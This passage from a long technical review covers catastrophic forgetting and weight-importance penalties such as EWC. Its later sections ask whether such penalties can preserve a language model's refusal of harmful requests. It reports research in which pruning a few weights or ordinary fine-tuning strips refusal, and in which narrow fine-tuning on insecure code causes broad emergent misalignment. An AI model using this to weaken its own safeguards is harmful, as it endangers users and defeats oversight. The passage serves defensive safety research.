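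### Was the baseline too weak?

Those experiments produced very large gains. Liu and Chang trained networks on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, adding new categories in steps and storing no old images. When tested, the network had to choose among all the categories it had seen, without knowing which step an image came from. In some series, the network learned 40 or 50 categories before the first step. The table gives the final accuracy, averaged over three runs.

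| Series | Categories in the last step | EWC | MAS | Reversed logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large first task, then 5 steps | 10 | 11.44% | 21.06% | 66.18% |
| Large first task, then 10 steps | 5 | 5.76% | 13.72% | 58.94% |
| Large first task, then 20 steps | 3 | 3.73% | 7.86% | 43.43% |
| 5 equal tasks | 20 | 20.78% | 45.33% | 54.80% |
| 10 equal tasks | 10 | 10.60% | 24.36% | 35.02% |
| 20 equal tasks | 5 | 5.28% | 11.47% | 17.17% |

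EWC's accuracy closely follows the number of categories in the last step. A network that recognised every image from that step but had forgotten everything else would score 10%, 5%, 3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. EWC therefore seems to have protected almost none of the earlier learning in any of the six series.

This could be a real failure of EWC. Choosing among all the old and new categories is much harder than choosing within a known task, and Li and colleagues also found that EWC did not help in this kind of test. It scored 19.21% on split MNIST, against a baseline of 19.87%, and 5.82% on CIFAR-100, against 5.88%.

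But λ may also have been too small. Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, whose version of EWC is batched and so needs an unusually large λ. Batching alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because their published outline of the new method also combines the gradients in a batch before squaring them, and batched EWC did well in van de Ven's experiments once he found the right λ.

The overall size of the scores is a more likely cause. Liu and Chang added up the scores of the last-layer weights for one CIFAR-100 class, using images of that class. The total was 0.219 for EWC and 41.38 with reversed logits. If both methods used the same λ, the penalty on these weights was about 190 times as strong with reversed logits. Their supplement gives results with reversed logits for λ from 1,000 to 50,000, and the best were at about 10,000 to 20,000. It includes no such search for EWC.

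Their experiment with a network that handles both images and text supports the same conclusion. The network learned four tasks in a row, with settings taken from an existing benchmark. At the end, its average accuracy was 42.99% with EWC and 52.59% with reversed logits, but its accuracy on the newest task was almost identical (59.30% and 59.38%). Reversed logits, which gives larger scores, prevented more forgetting without making the network worse at learning the new task, so a larger λ might have helped EWC too.

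However, a stronger penalty can't fully explain the ImageNet results. In the series with 10 steps after a large first task, a network that stopped learning after the first 50 categories could score at most 50%. With reversed logits, the network reached 58.94%, so it must have kept some old categories while learning new ones. The method also did far better than MAS, whose scores do not vanish. On CIFAR-100, it even beat iCaRL, a replay method that stored 20 images per old category. In a similar series of 10 steps, its accuracy averaged 60.94% across the steps, compared with 54.19% for the better of two versions of iCaRL.

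Reversing the logits therefore seems useful, although Liu and Chang do not claim that it makes EWC the best available method. The 53-percentage-point gap between 5.76% and 58.94% is much weaker evidence of how inaccurate EWC's scores are. To measure that, researchers would need to find the best λ for each method, or scale both sets of scores to the same average before comparing them.

### Does importance weighting beat a uniform penalty?

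If the square root of the Fisher information works about as well as the Fisher information itself, the differences between scores might matter less than EWC's derivation implies. A uniform penalty removes those differences. It did worse than EWC in the test by Kirkpatrick and colleagues described in the first section, but that comparison covered only three tasks, and a weaker uniform penalty might have better balanced remembering old tasks against learning new ones.

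Li and colleagues report a broader comparison, in which the network knew which task each image came from.

| Tasks | EWC | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 99.59% | 95.93% |
| Shuffled digits | 94.55% | 78.17% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 75.96% | 61.82% |

The paper describes the baseline in two conflicting ways. In the account of the method, the baseline trains on each task without any penalty. In the discussion of the results, EWC beats a baseline that replaces the Fisher information with an identity matrix, which would give every weight an importance score of 1. If the baseline had no penalty, the table shows only that EWC is better than no protection. If it had a uniform penalty, the table is good evidence for importance weighting, provided that the researchers searched for the best λ for each method.

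The same paper includes a clearer comparison, in experiments on merging models. Researchers can combine several fine-tuned versions of a model into one by averaging their weights. Fisher merging gives more influence to the models in which a weight has a higher importance score:

merged weight = Σ (importance score × weight) / Σ importance score,

where the sums run over the models. This is also the value that minimises the sum of importance penalties anchored at each model's weights. If all the scores are equal, the formula becomes a plain average, so comparing the two tests importance weighting against a uniform penalty.

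Fisher merging of eight versions of a language model, each fine-tuned on a different dataset, gave an average accuracy of 53.6%, compared with 48.5% for plain averaging. But plain averaging did better on three of the eight datasets, and on one of them it scored 45.1% while Fisher merging scored 12.6%. In another experiment, which used text classifiers and a more elaborate merging formula, the averages were almost equal (93.99% and 93.88%). Importance weighting can help, but these results don't suggest a large or reliable advantage.

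Other experiments in *Fishers for Free?* compare importance scores with random choice. When the researchers removed 75% of the weights from an image classifier, accuracy was 64.8% if they used the Fisher information to choose which weights to remove, and 58.8% if they chose at random. With only 25% removed, the difference was about one point. They also undid fine-tuning in some of a language model's weights. The average score across a set of language tasks was 82.4 when they kept it in the weights with the highest importance scores, and 73.2 when they chose at random.

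The scores are clearly better than chance at identifying weights that matter. But these two tests are easier than EWC's task because they require only a rough ranking of the weights. EWC also requires the scores to measure how much damage a change of a given size would do, because it weighs that damage against the benefit to the new task.

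## What would still go wrong if importance were measured perfectly?

Suppose every importance score equalled the exact curvature of the old loss with respect to its weight, measured at the anchor on all the old data. The importance penalty could still fail, because one number per weight leaves out much of what determines the old loss.

### Weights that act together

Take 1,000 weights that feed the same unit, and let Δᵢ be how far weight i has moved from its anchor. Suppose the old loss depends only on the sum of the changes:

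old loss = ½k(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀₀₀)².

The curvature for each weight is k, so every importance score is k. With λ = 1, the penalty is

½k(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δ₁₀₀₀²).

If training raises each of the 1,000 weights by 0.01, the changes add up to 10 and the old loss rises by ½k × 10² = 50k. The penalty is ½k × 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.05k, a thousandth of that increase.

Raising λ to 1,000 would correct this case but make the penalty too large in others. If half the weights rise by 0.01 and the other half fall by 0.01, the changes sum to zero and the old loss stays the same, yet the penalty would now be 50k. The same problem occurs with two weights if the old loss is ½k(Δ₁ − Δ₂)². Raising both weights by 1 leaves the old loss unchanged, but the penalty with λ = 1 is k. This would needlessly hinder learning a new task that requires both weights to rise together.

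Random noise would not reveal the problem. If each of the 1,000 weights changed by an independent random amount of typical size 0.01, most of the changes would cancel, and the old loss would rise by 0.05k on average, as the penalty predicts. But training on a new task can push all the weights the same way, so a penalty can pass a noise test like the one on the Atari network and still allow serious forgetting.

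### Adding the missing curvature

Recording how the weights interact could help, but even a layer with 10,000 weights, connecting 100 units to 100 others, has a full curvature matrix of 100 million entries. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ritter, Botev and Barber, 2018) approximates this matrix by combining two much smaller ones. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other how the loss curves when the signals into its output units change together. Together they have 20,000 entries for this layer, twice as many as storing one importance score per weight. The method ignores interactions between layers.

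This penalty kept average accuracy above 90% on 50 shuffled digit tasks. That is almost as good as training on all the data together, and clearly better than penalties that treat weights separately. Ritter and colleagues then trained a network on five image datasets in a row. The table shows its accuracy on each dataset after training on the last one.

| Penalty | Digits | Letters | Clothing | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Average |
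|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI | 87.27% | 79.12% | 84.61% | 77.44% | 57.61% | 77.21% |
| EWC | 97.83% | 94.73% | 89.13% | 79.80% | 53.29% | 82.96% |
| EWC with interactions within layers | 97.85% | 94.92% | 89.31% | 85.75% | 58.78% | 85.32% |

Almost all of the improvement over ordinary EWC is on the last two datasets. Ordinary EWC already preserved performance on the early datasets well, so its main fault here was blocking weight changes that would have done little harm to that performance, as in the two-weight example. The researchers chose the best λ for each method, though, and a smaller λ would probably have shifted some of the loss to the earlier datasets.

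Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are an extreme case. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, trained one small enough that they could calculate its full Fisher information matrix. A diagonal approximation had a relative error of nearly 1.0, about as bad as replacing the whole matrix with zeros. The 1,000-weight example has almost the same error (0.9995), because nearly all of its curvature lies in the interactions between weights.

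The cause in diffusion models is that the slopes for different images point in almost the same direction when the images are mostly noise. One direction then captures most of the curvature, and the penalty for a task can be

(λ/2) × c × (μ₁Δ₁ + μ₂Δ₂ + …)²,

where μᵢ is the average slope for weight i and c is a constant. If every μᵢ is the same, this has the form of the old loss in the 1,000-weight example. It costs no more to calculate than ordinary EWC. But it relies on a property of diffusion models, so the same shortcut may not work for a classifier.

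A better estimate of curvature made little difference by itself. Wang and colleagues trained models to generate new categories of images in stages, and scored them by the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. On 1,000 ImageNet categories, the average score was 74.3 with the penalty that used the better estimate and 86.1 with ordinary EWC. On handwritten digits, the average was 65.2 with the new penalty and 62.2 with EWC, while a model trained on all the digits at once scored 2.6.

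### Far from the anchor

Even a complete curvature matrix describes the old loss only near the anchor. The earlier one-weight model, which answers "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), is an example. If x is 1, the right answer is "yes", and training has brought w to about 4.6, the model gives that answer a probability of 0.99, and the exact importance score is 0.0099. The table compares the true change in the old loss with the penalty at λ = 1.

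| Weight moves from 4.6 to | Probability of "yes" | True change in old loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | +0.68 | 0.10 |
| −4.6 | 0.01 | +4.60 | 0.42 |
| 9.2 | 0.9999 | −0.01 | 0.10 |

When an answer is confident, the loss is nearly flat nearby but steeper further away. The penalty reflects only the flat part, so it underestimates the damage by a factor of 7 in the first row and 11 in the second. In the last row, the move slightly improves the old answer, but the penalty is as large as for the move to 0.

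A researcher who still had the old data could recalculate the curvature at the network's latest weights after each task. Ritter and colleagues tried this, and it made no significant difference on the 50 shuffled tasks. On the five image datasets, with separate scores for each weight, average accuracy was 82.55% with recalculation and 82.96% with ordinary EWC. These results are good evidence that old scores can remain useful as the network learns more tasks. They are weaker evidence that the quadratic approximation is accurate, because recalculating the curvature between tasks doesn't correct for errors that arise as the weights change during a task.

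If the approximation matched the old loss, a penalty strength of λ = 1 would give old and new tasks their proper weights. On the shuffled digits, the best value was 3 even when the approximation included interactions within layers, and Ritter and colleagues conclude that the approximation let the network change too easily. The one-weight model shows how that could happen, although missing interactions between layers could have the same effect.

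EWC assumes that a good solution for the new task exists near the anchor, and the problem is harder when none does. Wang and colleagues suggest that training can take a large network to separate regions of weight space for different tasks, which would explain why both penalties failed on their image generators. However, they didn't map these regions. Their evidence is the forgetting itself, which a badly chosen λ could also cause.

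### Distinctions that no task taught

A network can keep everything it learned about zeros and ones, keep everything it learned about twos and threes, and still be unable to tell a zero from a two. Whether this counts as forgetting depends on the test. The standard terms come from a comparison by van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, which used the five pairs of digits in split MNIST:

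- **Task-incremental:** the network knows which pair an image comes from and chooses between the two digits.
- **Domain-incremental:** the network doesn't know the pair, and only says whether the image shows the first or the second digit of its pair. For these pairs, that means even or odd.
- **Class-incremental:** the network doesn't know the pair and must name the digit, choosing among all ten.

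The table gives average accuracy over 20 runs. In the output-matching method, the network learns the new digits while matching the old network's predictions on the same new images. Generated replay uses a second network that learns to produce images like the old ones.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.19% | 59.21% | 19.90% |
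| EWC | 98.64% | 63.95% | 20.01% |
| SI | 99.09% | 65.36% | 19.99% |
| Output matching on new images | 99.57% | 71.50% | 23.85% |
| Generated replay | 99.50% | 95.72% | 90.79% |
| Generated replay with output matching | 99.61% | 96.83% | 91.79% |
| Training on all data together | 99.66% | 98.42% | 97.94% |

In the class-incremental setting, EWC and SI score 20%, the score of a network that recognises only the last two of ten digits. A weak penalty probably doesn't explain this, because van de Ven and Tolias searched a much wider range of penalty strengths than usual and chose values several orders of magnitude larger.

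Perfect importance scores would not have helped. While the network learns zeros and ones, only the outputs for those two digits are in use, so the old loss doesn't depend on the weights leading to the outputs for 2 and 3, and their correct importance score is zero. The network then trains only on images of twos and threes, and one easy way to lower the loss is to raise those two outputs for every image. Suppose an image of a zero still gives 6 for "0" and 1 for "1", but now gives 10 for "2". The network classifies the image as a 2, even though it has perfectly preserved the old distinction, with the output for "0" still higher than the output for "1".

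Replay solves this by showing the network zeros and twos together, so that calling every image a two or a three raises the loss. Van de Ven and Tolias also tested iCaRL, which stores real images, and it reached 94.57% with room for 2,000 of them. They caution that handwritten digits are easy to generate and that replay from a generator might do worse on more complicated images.

The domain-incremental results depend more on the tasks. EWC barely helped the network tell even digits from odd ones. On ten shuffled digit tasks, where the network has to name the digit without knowing which shuffle was used, EWC reached 94.31% and SI 95.33%, close to generated replay (95.09%) and well above no protection (78.51%). Every one of those tasks has the same ten digits as possible answers, so the network has already practised every distinction the test requires.

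Some evidence suggests that the class-incremental failure may not be inevitable. Ritter and colleagues trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, with all ten outputs in use from the start. Earlier researchers had reported just over 50% for EWC, as expected from a network that can recognize only half of the digits. Ritter and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths, up to a million times the standard one, and did considerably better. Because all ten outputs were in use, the network learned during the first task that none of the images were digits from 5 to 9. The penalty could protect this learning, but the outputs for those digits were also strongly suppressed when the second task began. The reversed-logits method also retained some old ImageNet categories without replay, mainly when it began with a large first task.

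### Protection that accumulates

Importance scores add up over a series of tasks. Take one weight and suppose that task t has the loss ½(w − aₜ)², where aₜ is the value it prefers. Every task then gives the weight an importance score of 1. With a single anchor and λ = 1, the total score before task t is t − 1, and the network minimises

½(w − aₜ)² + ½(t − 1)(w − wₜ₋₁)².

Setting the slope to zero gives

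wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + (aₜ − wₜ₋₁)/t.

This is a running average of every task's preferred value. The second task moves the weight halfway to its own preferred value, the tenth moves it a tenth of the way, and the fiftieth moves it only 2%.

If every task matters equally, this is the right answer because it matches the result of joint training, as in the earlier three-task example. But networks have many weights, and joint training could arrange for conflicting tasks to use different ones. When a network learns the tasks one at a time, the conflict may appear only after earlier tasks have raised the importance scores of the weights that would need to change.

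Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026), in *NORACL*, derive how network size affects this. They consider a network that has to link each of a series of random patterns to an answer, treating every pattern as a new task. It has M hidden units, and each pattern adds an average of 1/M to the importance score of each output weight. After t patterns the total is t/M, and the share of the next pattern that the network can absorb is

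1 / (1 + t/M).

With one hidden unit, this gives the running average again. With 100 units, the share is 91% after 10 patterns, 50% after 100 and 9% after 1,000. A larger network postpones the rigidity, but to choose its size, a developer would have to know how many tasks are coming and how much they have in common.

NORACL remedies this by letting the network grow. The network starts small and adds units to a layer when nearly all the existing ones produce independent patterns of activity and most of the layer's weights have high Fisher information. A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so adding it doesn't change the network's answers. Its importance scores also start at zero. On ten shuffled digit tasks, a network that grew to 49,000 weights reached 79.4%, against 73.3% for a fixed network of 55,000. On rotated digit tasks, which have more in common, the fixed network did about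 as well (75.2% against 74.9%).

Growth only slowed the decline over a longer series. After 50 shuffled tasks, the growing network averaged about 48%, better than a fixed network of the same final size but far below the 90% that Ritter and colleagues reached on a similar series. Their network was not much bigger, at about 90,000 weights against roughly 60,000. The training also differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the lost capacity came from treating weights separately. The NORACL experiments also used a moving average of the importance scores instead of the sum in the derivation. A moving average levels off, so the 1/t decline cannot fully explain the results.

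How much rigidity matters also depends on how the world changes. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (Chua, Precup and Richards, 2026), agents learned to control simulated bodies whose mass drifted gradually up and down. EWC and a version of the Benna–Fusi chain outperformed methods that restore plasticity by resetting some of the network's weights. This kind of drift returns the agent to conditions close to those it has already met, so old learning stays useful. The experiment supports strong protection in a world that changes slowly and repeats itself, which is very different from a series of unrelated patterns.

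### Does forgetting follow the weights or the outputs?

All of these limits come from using distance in weights as a stand-in for what the network does. If the stand-in is poor, measuring the change in the network's outputs should predict forgetting better. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p_old(y) × log(p_old(y) / p_new(y)),

where the sum runs over the possible answers y to an input. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed, and it grows quickly if the new model has nearly abandoned an answer that the old one favoured.

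Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and a wrong one, C. The old model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. One training method changes these to 0.74, 0.25 and 0.01, and another changes them to 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Both new models are right 99% of the time, but the KL divergence from the old model is 0.43 for the first and 2.74 for the second, because the second has switched from A to B without any gain in accuracy.

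In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that this difference determines how much a model forgets. They trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones and to recognise clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so the network could solve the digit task in many ways. They varied the further training and checked how well different measures of change in the network predicted its loss of accuracy on clothing.

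| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, on digit images | 0.96 |
| KL divergence with old and new models swapped | 0.93 |
| Squared weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Squared change in internal activity | 0.55 |
| Total absolute weight change | 0.34 |

The third row is close to EWC's penalty, evaluated after training. It did better than the unweighted total but much worse than KL divergence, even though its Fisher information came from the old task's images and the KL divergence used only the new task's images. When the weights change only slightly, half the Fisher-weighted change approximates the KL divergence on the same inputs, provided the calculation includes all interactions between weights. EWC can therefore be seen as a local, simplified output-matching penalty, and the simplifications may explain part of the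 gap.

An intervention provides stronger evidence than the correlation alone. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would minimize the KL divergence and trained a network on them. It forgot less than any of the other networks they compared when accuracy on the new task was the same.

This could also explain a difference between two ways of training language models. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers supplied by someone else. In reinforcement learning, it usually produces its own answers and training strengthens the successful ones, which keeps it close to what it already does. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model with three billion weights on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, reinforcement learning left its other abilities almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning achieved similar gains on the trained tasks but weakened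 the model's other abilities much more.

KL divergence predicted forgetting less well in language models, where its R² was 0.71, and later work has found even weaker relationships. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, or an R² of about 0.27 for a linear fit. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), more divergence was associated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another. Each of those correlations is based on only six models, and with so few, even a correlation of 0.8 could be due to chance.

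Other results suggest that a model's outputs on the new task only partly explain forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning also preserved more of a model's internal circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular computation, while learning the new task more slowly. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot-control models on a series of tasks and concludes that reinforcement learning alone is not enough to prevent forgetting. Using a large pretrained model and training only a small set of added weights also mattered.

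It is also unclear why a network's outputs on new inputs should indicate what happens to its outputs on old ones. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no explanation of the mechanism. Relying on new inputs alone can fail, as it did on the shuffled digits. Matching the old network's outputs on new images gave 72.64% accuracy in the domain-incremental setting, worse than no protection. After a different shuffle, the old network's predictions are close to meaningless, and preserving them interferes with learning.

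### Penalties against replay in large models

Replay measures the old loss directly at the network's current weights, so it includes all the interactions between weights and still works far from the anchor. It can also put old and new categories in the same batch. However, it requires storing or generating old data and spending part of the training on it.

*From Weights to Features* (2026) compared EWC with other methods at larger scale, on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. EWC scored 0.973 for retention, compared with 0.92 for unprotected training, but it learned the new tasks less well than any other method. Its overall score was only 0.008 above that of unprotected training. A method that penalised changes in the model's internal features, and kept a store of material from earlier tasks, retained as much as EWC and learned more. The researchers chose EWC's λ on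 separate validation data, so an arbitrary setting does not explain the result. However, the model forgot little even without protection, so every method had little room to improve.

Replay does not always slow new learning. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on English, then French, then German. For the largest model, with six billion weights, the final loss averaged across the three languages was 1.47 without replay, 1.08 when a quarter of the training was replay and 0.97 when half was. In the smaller models, replay also lowered the loss on each language just after the model had learned it. The comparison did not include an importance penalty.

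The methods can also work together. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combines replay with a penalty on KL divergence. Wang and colleagues combined replay and output matching by training each new image generator to imitate its predecessor on images the predecessor produced, and they added an importance penalty. The table shows their results on ImageNet, where lower is better in both columns.

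| Method | Average distance from real images | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary EWC | 86.1 | 34.2 |
| One-direction penalty | 74.3 | 41.3 |
| Replay with output matching | 69.0 | 46.2 |
| Replay with output matching, plus ordinary EWC | 73.8 | 25.8 |
| Replay with output matching, plus one-direction penalty | 48.5 | 15.2 |
| Training on all data together | 11.7 | – |

Errors build up in replay from a generator, unlike replay of stored images, because each generator learns partly from its predecessor's imperfect images. On ImageNet, image quality began to deteriorate at around the tenth of 20 tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that replay guides the model towards weights that suit both old and new tasks, and that the penalty then limits the build-up of errors. Ordinary EWC, which scores each weight separately, reduced forgetting but made the images worse on average, whereas the penalty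 that included interactions between weights improved both. Wang and colleagues report one penalty strength, 15,000. If both penalties used it, some of the difference between them may be due to scale.

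## Can marking weights preserve a language model's values?

An importance penalty can protect a value such as honesty and still allow new learning only if the value depends much more on some weights than on others. Researchers have mostly studied the refusal of dangerous requests, a narrower behaviour than honesty, because they can test it quickly on a fixed list of prompts.

### Does refusal have its own weights?

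Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights that matter to refusal but not to general ability. In two versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion weights, they found that such weights made up about 3% of each model. Without these weights, the models complied with most harmful requests but kept nearly all of their general ability.

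Refusal probably depends on more of the model than the 3% of weights that Wei and colleagues identified. To refuse a request for help with fraud, a model has to understand the request and recognise the harm. They deliberately excluded weights that also matter for ordinary tasks, so their figure covers only the part of refusal they could separate from everything else.

In the same paper, Wei and colleagues froze the safety-critical weights and fine-tuned the rest of the model. Freezing a weight is like giving it an unlimited importance penalty, but it protected refusal only when the rest of the model changed little. They suggest that further training can create new pathways around the original mechanism. Marking could then preserve the mechanism while the model stopped relying on it.

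Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, compared the weights of five Llama and Qwen models, the largest with seven billion weights, before and after alignment training. For each model, they found the directions in weight space (patterns of simultaneous change in many weights) that accounted for most of the difference. If those directions were specific to safety, later training on maths should have changed the weights mostly in other directions.

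Training on maths and training on harmful examples put similar shares of their weight changes into the alignment directions. Changes in these directions also had more effect than equally large changes in random directions, whether the training improved the model's maths or made it more harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the directions reflect learning in general.

They then trained models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples. In one Qwen model, this raised maths accuracy from 61% to 73% and average harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a five-point scale. Across the models, removing the changes along the alignment directions made them less harmful but worse at maths. Removing the changes along random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and lowered maths accuracy less.

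These findings are compatible with those of Wei and colleagues. Some weights may matter to refusal and little else, while refusal also depends on many weights that the model uses for everything. Protecting only the refusal-specific weights would leave refusal vulnerable, and protecting the shared weights too would limit useful learning. However, Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear directions, so safety might be separable in some more complicated way.

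A model's internal activity may be easier to separate than its weights. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) found that a simple linear classifier could usually recognise harmful requests from a model's activity before it wrote anything. Ponkshe and colleagues report that harmful and harmless prompts produce activity in largely overlapping directions. Both results can hold, because the two kinds of prompt can vary mainly along the same directions and still differ consistently along a minor one. But a model can recognise that a request is harmful without caring about the harm or even refusing.

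### Why harmless training reaches sensitive weights

Harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusal, although it might be expected to miss the relevant directions if refusal depends strongly on only a few. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) quantify this expectation in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. When weights change in a random direction, an average of d/n of the squared change falls within d sensitive directions, where n is the number of weights. With 1,000 sensitive directions among seven billion weights, this is about one part in seven million.

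Their explanation is that the path of training bends. At first, the slope of the new loss may have almost no component along a sensitive direction. But the slope changes as the weights move, and it can acquire one. If that component grows at a steady rate γ, the drift along the direction after training for time t is ½γt². Where the curvature of the old loss is c, the damage is then

½c(½γt²)² = cγ²t⁴/8.

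Springer and colleagues prove a lower bound on the damage that grows with the fourth power of training time early in training, provided that the new task's curvature pushes the weights into the sensitive directions. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies this bound by 16.

A defence that checks only the first step would miss this drift. An importance penalty would resist it, because the penalty pulls harder as weights move away from their anchors. But the pull might be too weak, since scores for individual weights can greatly underestimate the effect of many weights changing together. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for constraining both the weights and the model's internal activity, on the grounds that neither constraint is enough alone.

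### When a narrow lesson has broad effects

In 2025 Betley and others fine-tuned a model to answer programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for example by expressing racist views, as Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues describe in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

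This breadth suggests that the model's good conduct in different situations has some common basis. Other work that Kaczér and colleagues review traced the bad conduct in GPT-4o to a small number of internal features. That is encouraging for locating a value, but a feature is a pattern of activity to which a great many weights may contribute.

Kaczér and colleagues also cite evidence that becoming broadly misaligned takes a smaller change in the weights than learning the narrow bad behaviour alone. A penalty on weight changes could therefore make broad misalignment more likely. For example, if the broad change moves one weight by 1 and the narrow change moves a different weight by 2, a uniform penalty equal to the squared distance is 1 for the broad change and 4 for the narrow one, which favours broad misalignment. Marking weights could reverse this, depending on the importance scores. If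 the scores were 1 for the weight behind the broad change and 0.1 for the other, the penalties would be 1 and 0.4, which favours the narrow change.

### EWC against replay of safety examples

*Unforgotten Safety* tested EWC directly on refusal. The researchers first trained the base model LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples. Half were harmful requests paired with refusals, and the rest were harmless requests that looked harmful, included to teach the model not to refuse too readily. They then fine-tuned the model on one of three harmless tasks: solving maths problems, judging whether film reviews were positive, or writing Python code.

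They compared EWC with five other methods:

- **Hidden-state matching** is a close relative of an output-matching penalty. It penalises changes in the last layer of activity before the output, using only the new data.
- **Gradient projection** keeps some safety examples. If a training step would raise the loss on them, it removes the part of the step responsible.
- **Replay of stored outputs** keeps safety examples along with the raw outputs that the model gave after safety training, and penalises any departure from those outputs.
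- **Replay with unlearning** mixes safety examples into the training and adds a small unlearning step, guided by the Fisher information, before each learning step.
- **Model merging** waits until training is over. For each weight, it then keeps whichever change was larger, the one from safety training or the one from the new task.

The table gives the share of harmful requests the model complied with after fine-tuning, averaged over three test sets, followed by its success on the new task.

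| Protection | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% / 24.8% | 6.2% / 95.4% | 46.4% / 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8% | 1.6% / 92.2% | 8.7% / 8.5% |
| Hidden-state matching | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 94.5% | 4.3% / 18.9% |
| Gradient projection | 0.9% / 22.6% | 1.6% / 95.4% | 0.4% / 20.7% |
| Replay of stored outputs | 0.5% / 22.0% | 0.7% / 94.4% | 0.5% / 18.9% |
| Replay with unlearning | 0.2% / 22.0% | 0.2% / 87.3% | 0.0% / 20.1% |
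| Model merging | 16.0% / 22.8% | 2.2% / 90.4% | 9.3% / 14.6% |

On maths, EWC left most of the damage but reduced success by only one percentage point. This suggests that the penalty was too weak, and a larger λ might have done better. On code, EWC prevented most of the damage but cut success by more than half. No choice of λ seems likely to match replay of stored outputs, which did better on both measures.

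The comparison slightly favours the replay methods, because they had safety examples available throughout fine-tuning, while EWC used them only beforehand. But the replay methods needed very few examples. For maths, replay of stored outputs kept 250, equal to 5% of the new data. A provider that has done its own safety training can easily store that many, so the usual argument for EWC, that the old data may be unavailable, is weak here.

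Replay also did well in two other models fine-tuned on maths. With stored outputs, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B complied with 7.1% and 4.0% of harmful requests, compared with 83.7% and 78.8% without protection. Hidden-state matching gave 12.5% and 11.1%, but reduced Mistral's success on maths from 49.8% to 36.6%.

### Where importance penalties have helped

In *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result for importance marking. Their method, AlignGuard-LoRA, builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones.

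AlignGuard-LoRA calculates the Fisher information, including interactions between weights, and labels the most sensitive directions as critical to alignment. It then splits the fine-tuning update into a part along those directions and a remainder, and penalises each separately. Further terms discourage the two parts from altering the same weights or pointing in the same direction.

They assembled DriftCheck, a set of 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful one-line prompts, to measure the effect on safety. They report up to 50% less loss of alignment than with ordinary LoRA or full fine-tuning, and scores within a few points of full fine-tuning on a standard set of language tasks. When they removed the method's components one at a time, each removal made it worse at preserving safety.

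This is evidence that a Fisher-based penalty can protect refusal without blocking new learning. It is weaker evidence that the method finds the weights responsible for refusal. Das and colleagues define the Fisher information from the loss on the task, so a high value means the task loss is sensitive to changes in that direction. They found that even small changes along the high-Fisher directions reduced refusal, but if Ponkshe and colleagues are right, such directions may affect nearly everything the model does.

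Comparison with a uniform penalty of the same average strength would help show whether the choice of directions mattered. Replay would be a more demanding baseline than unprotected training. "Up to 50%" is the best result, not the average.

EWC made a more specific contribution in a robot-navigation model with seven billion weights. In *Act on What You See*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the original model's internal activity distinguished people from objects, but that the model didn't steer around them in systematically different ways. They first trained the model to leave more room for a person than for an object in the same place, then trained it to slow down or stop before a collision.

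After the first stage, the model treated people and objects differently, as intended, in 96% of test pairs. Collision training with ordinary LoRA reduced this share to 41%. Adding a separate pathway that carried information about people to the part of the model that chooses actions kept the share at 74%. The full method, which also added EWC and froze some of the weights, reached 93% and cut near-collisions from 2,460 to 334. Collision training also impaired behaviour in 25% of safe scenes without EWC and 3.6% with it.

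The choice of data for the importance scores also mattered here. The last improvement, to 93%, came when the researchers calculated the scores from the matched pairs of people and objects. They knew exactly which behaviour they wanted to keep and had thousands of examples of it. Leaving room for people is closer to a value than recognising digits, but it is still one behaviour in one kind of situation.

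### Forgetting a rule and learning to break it

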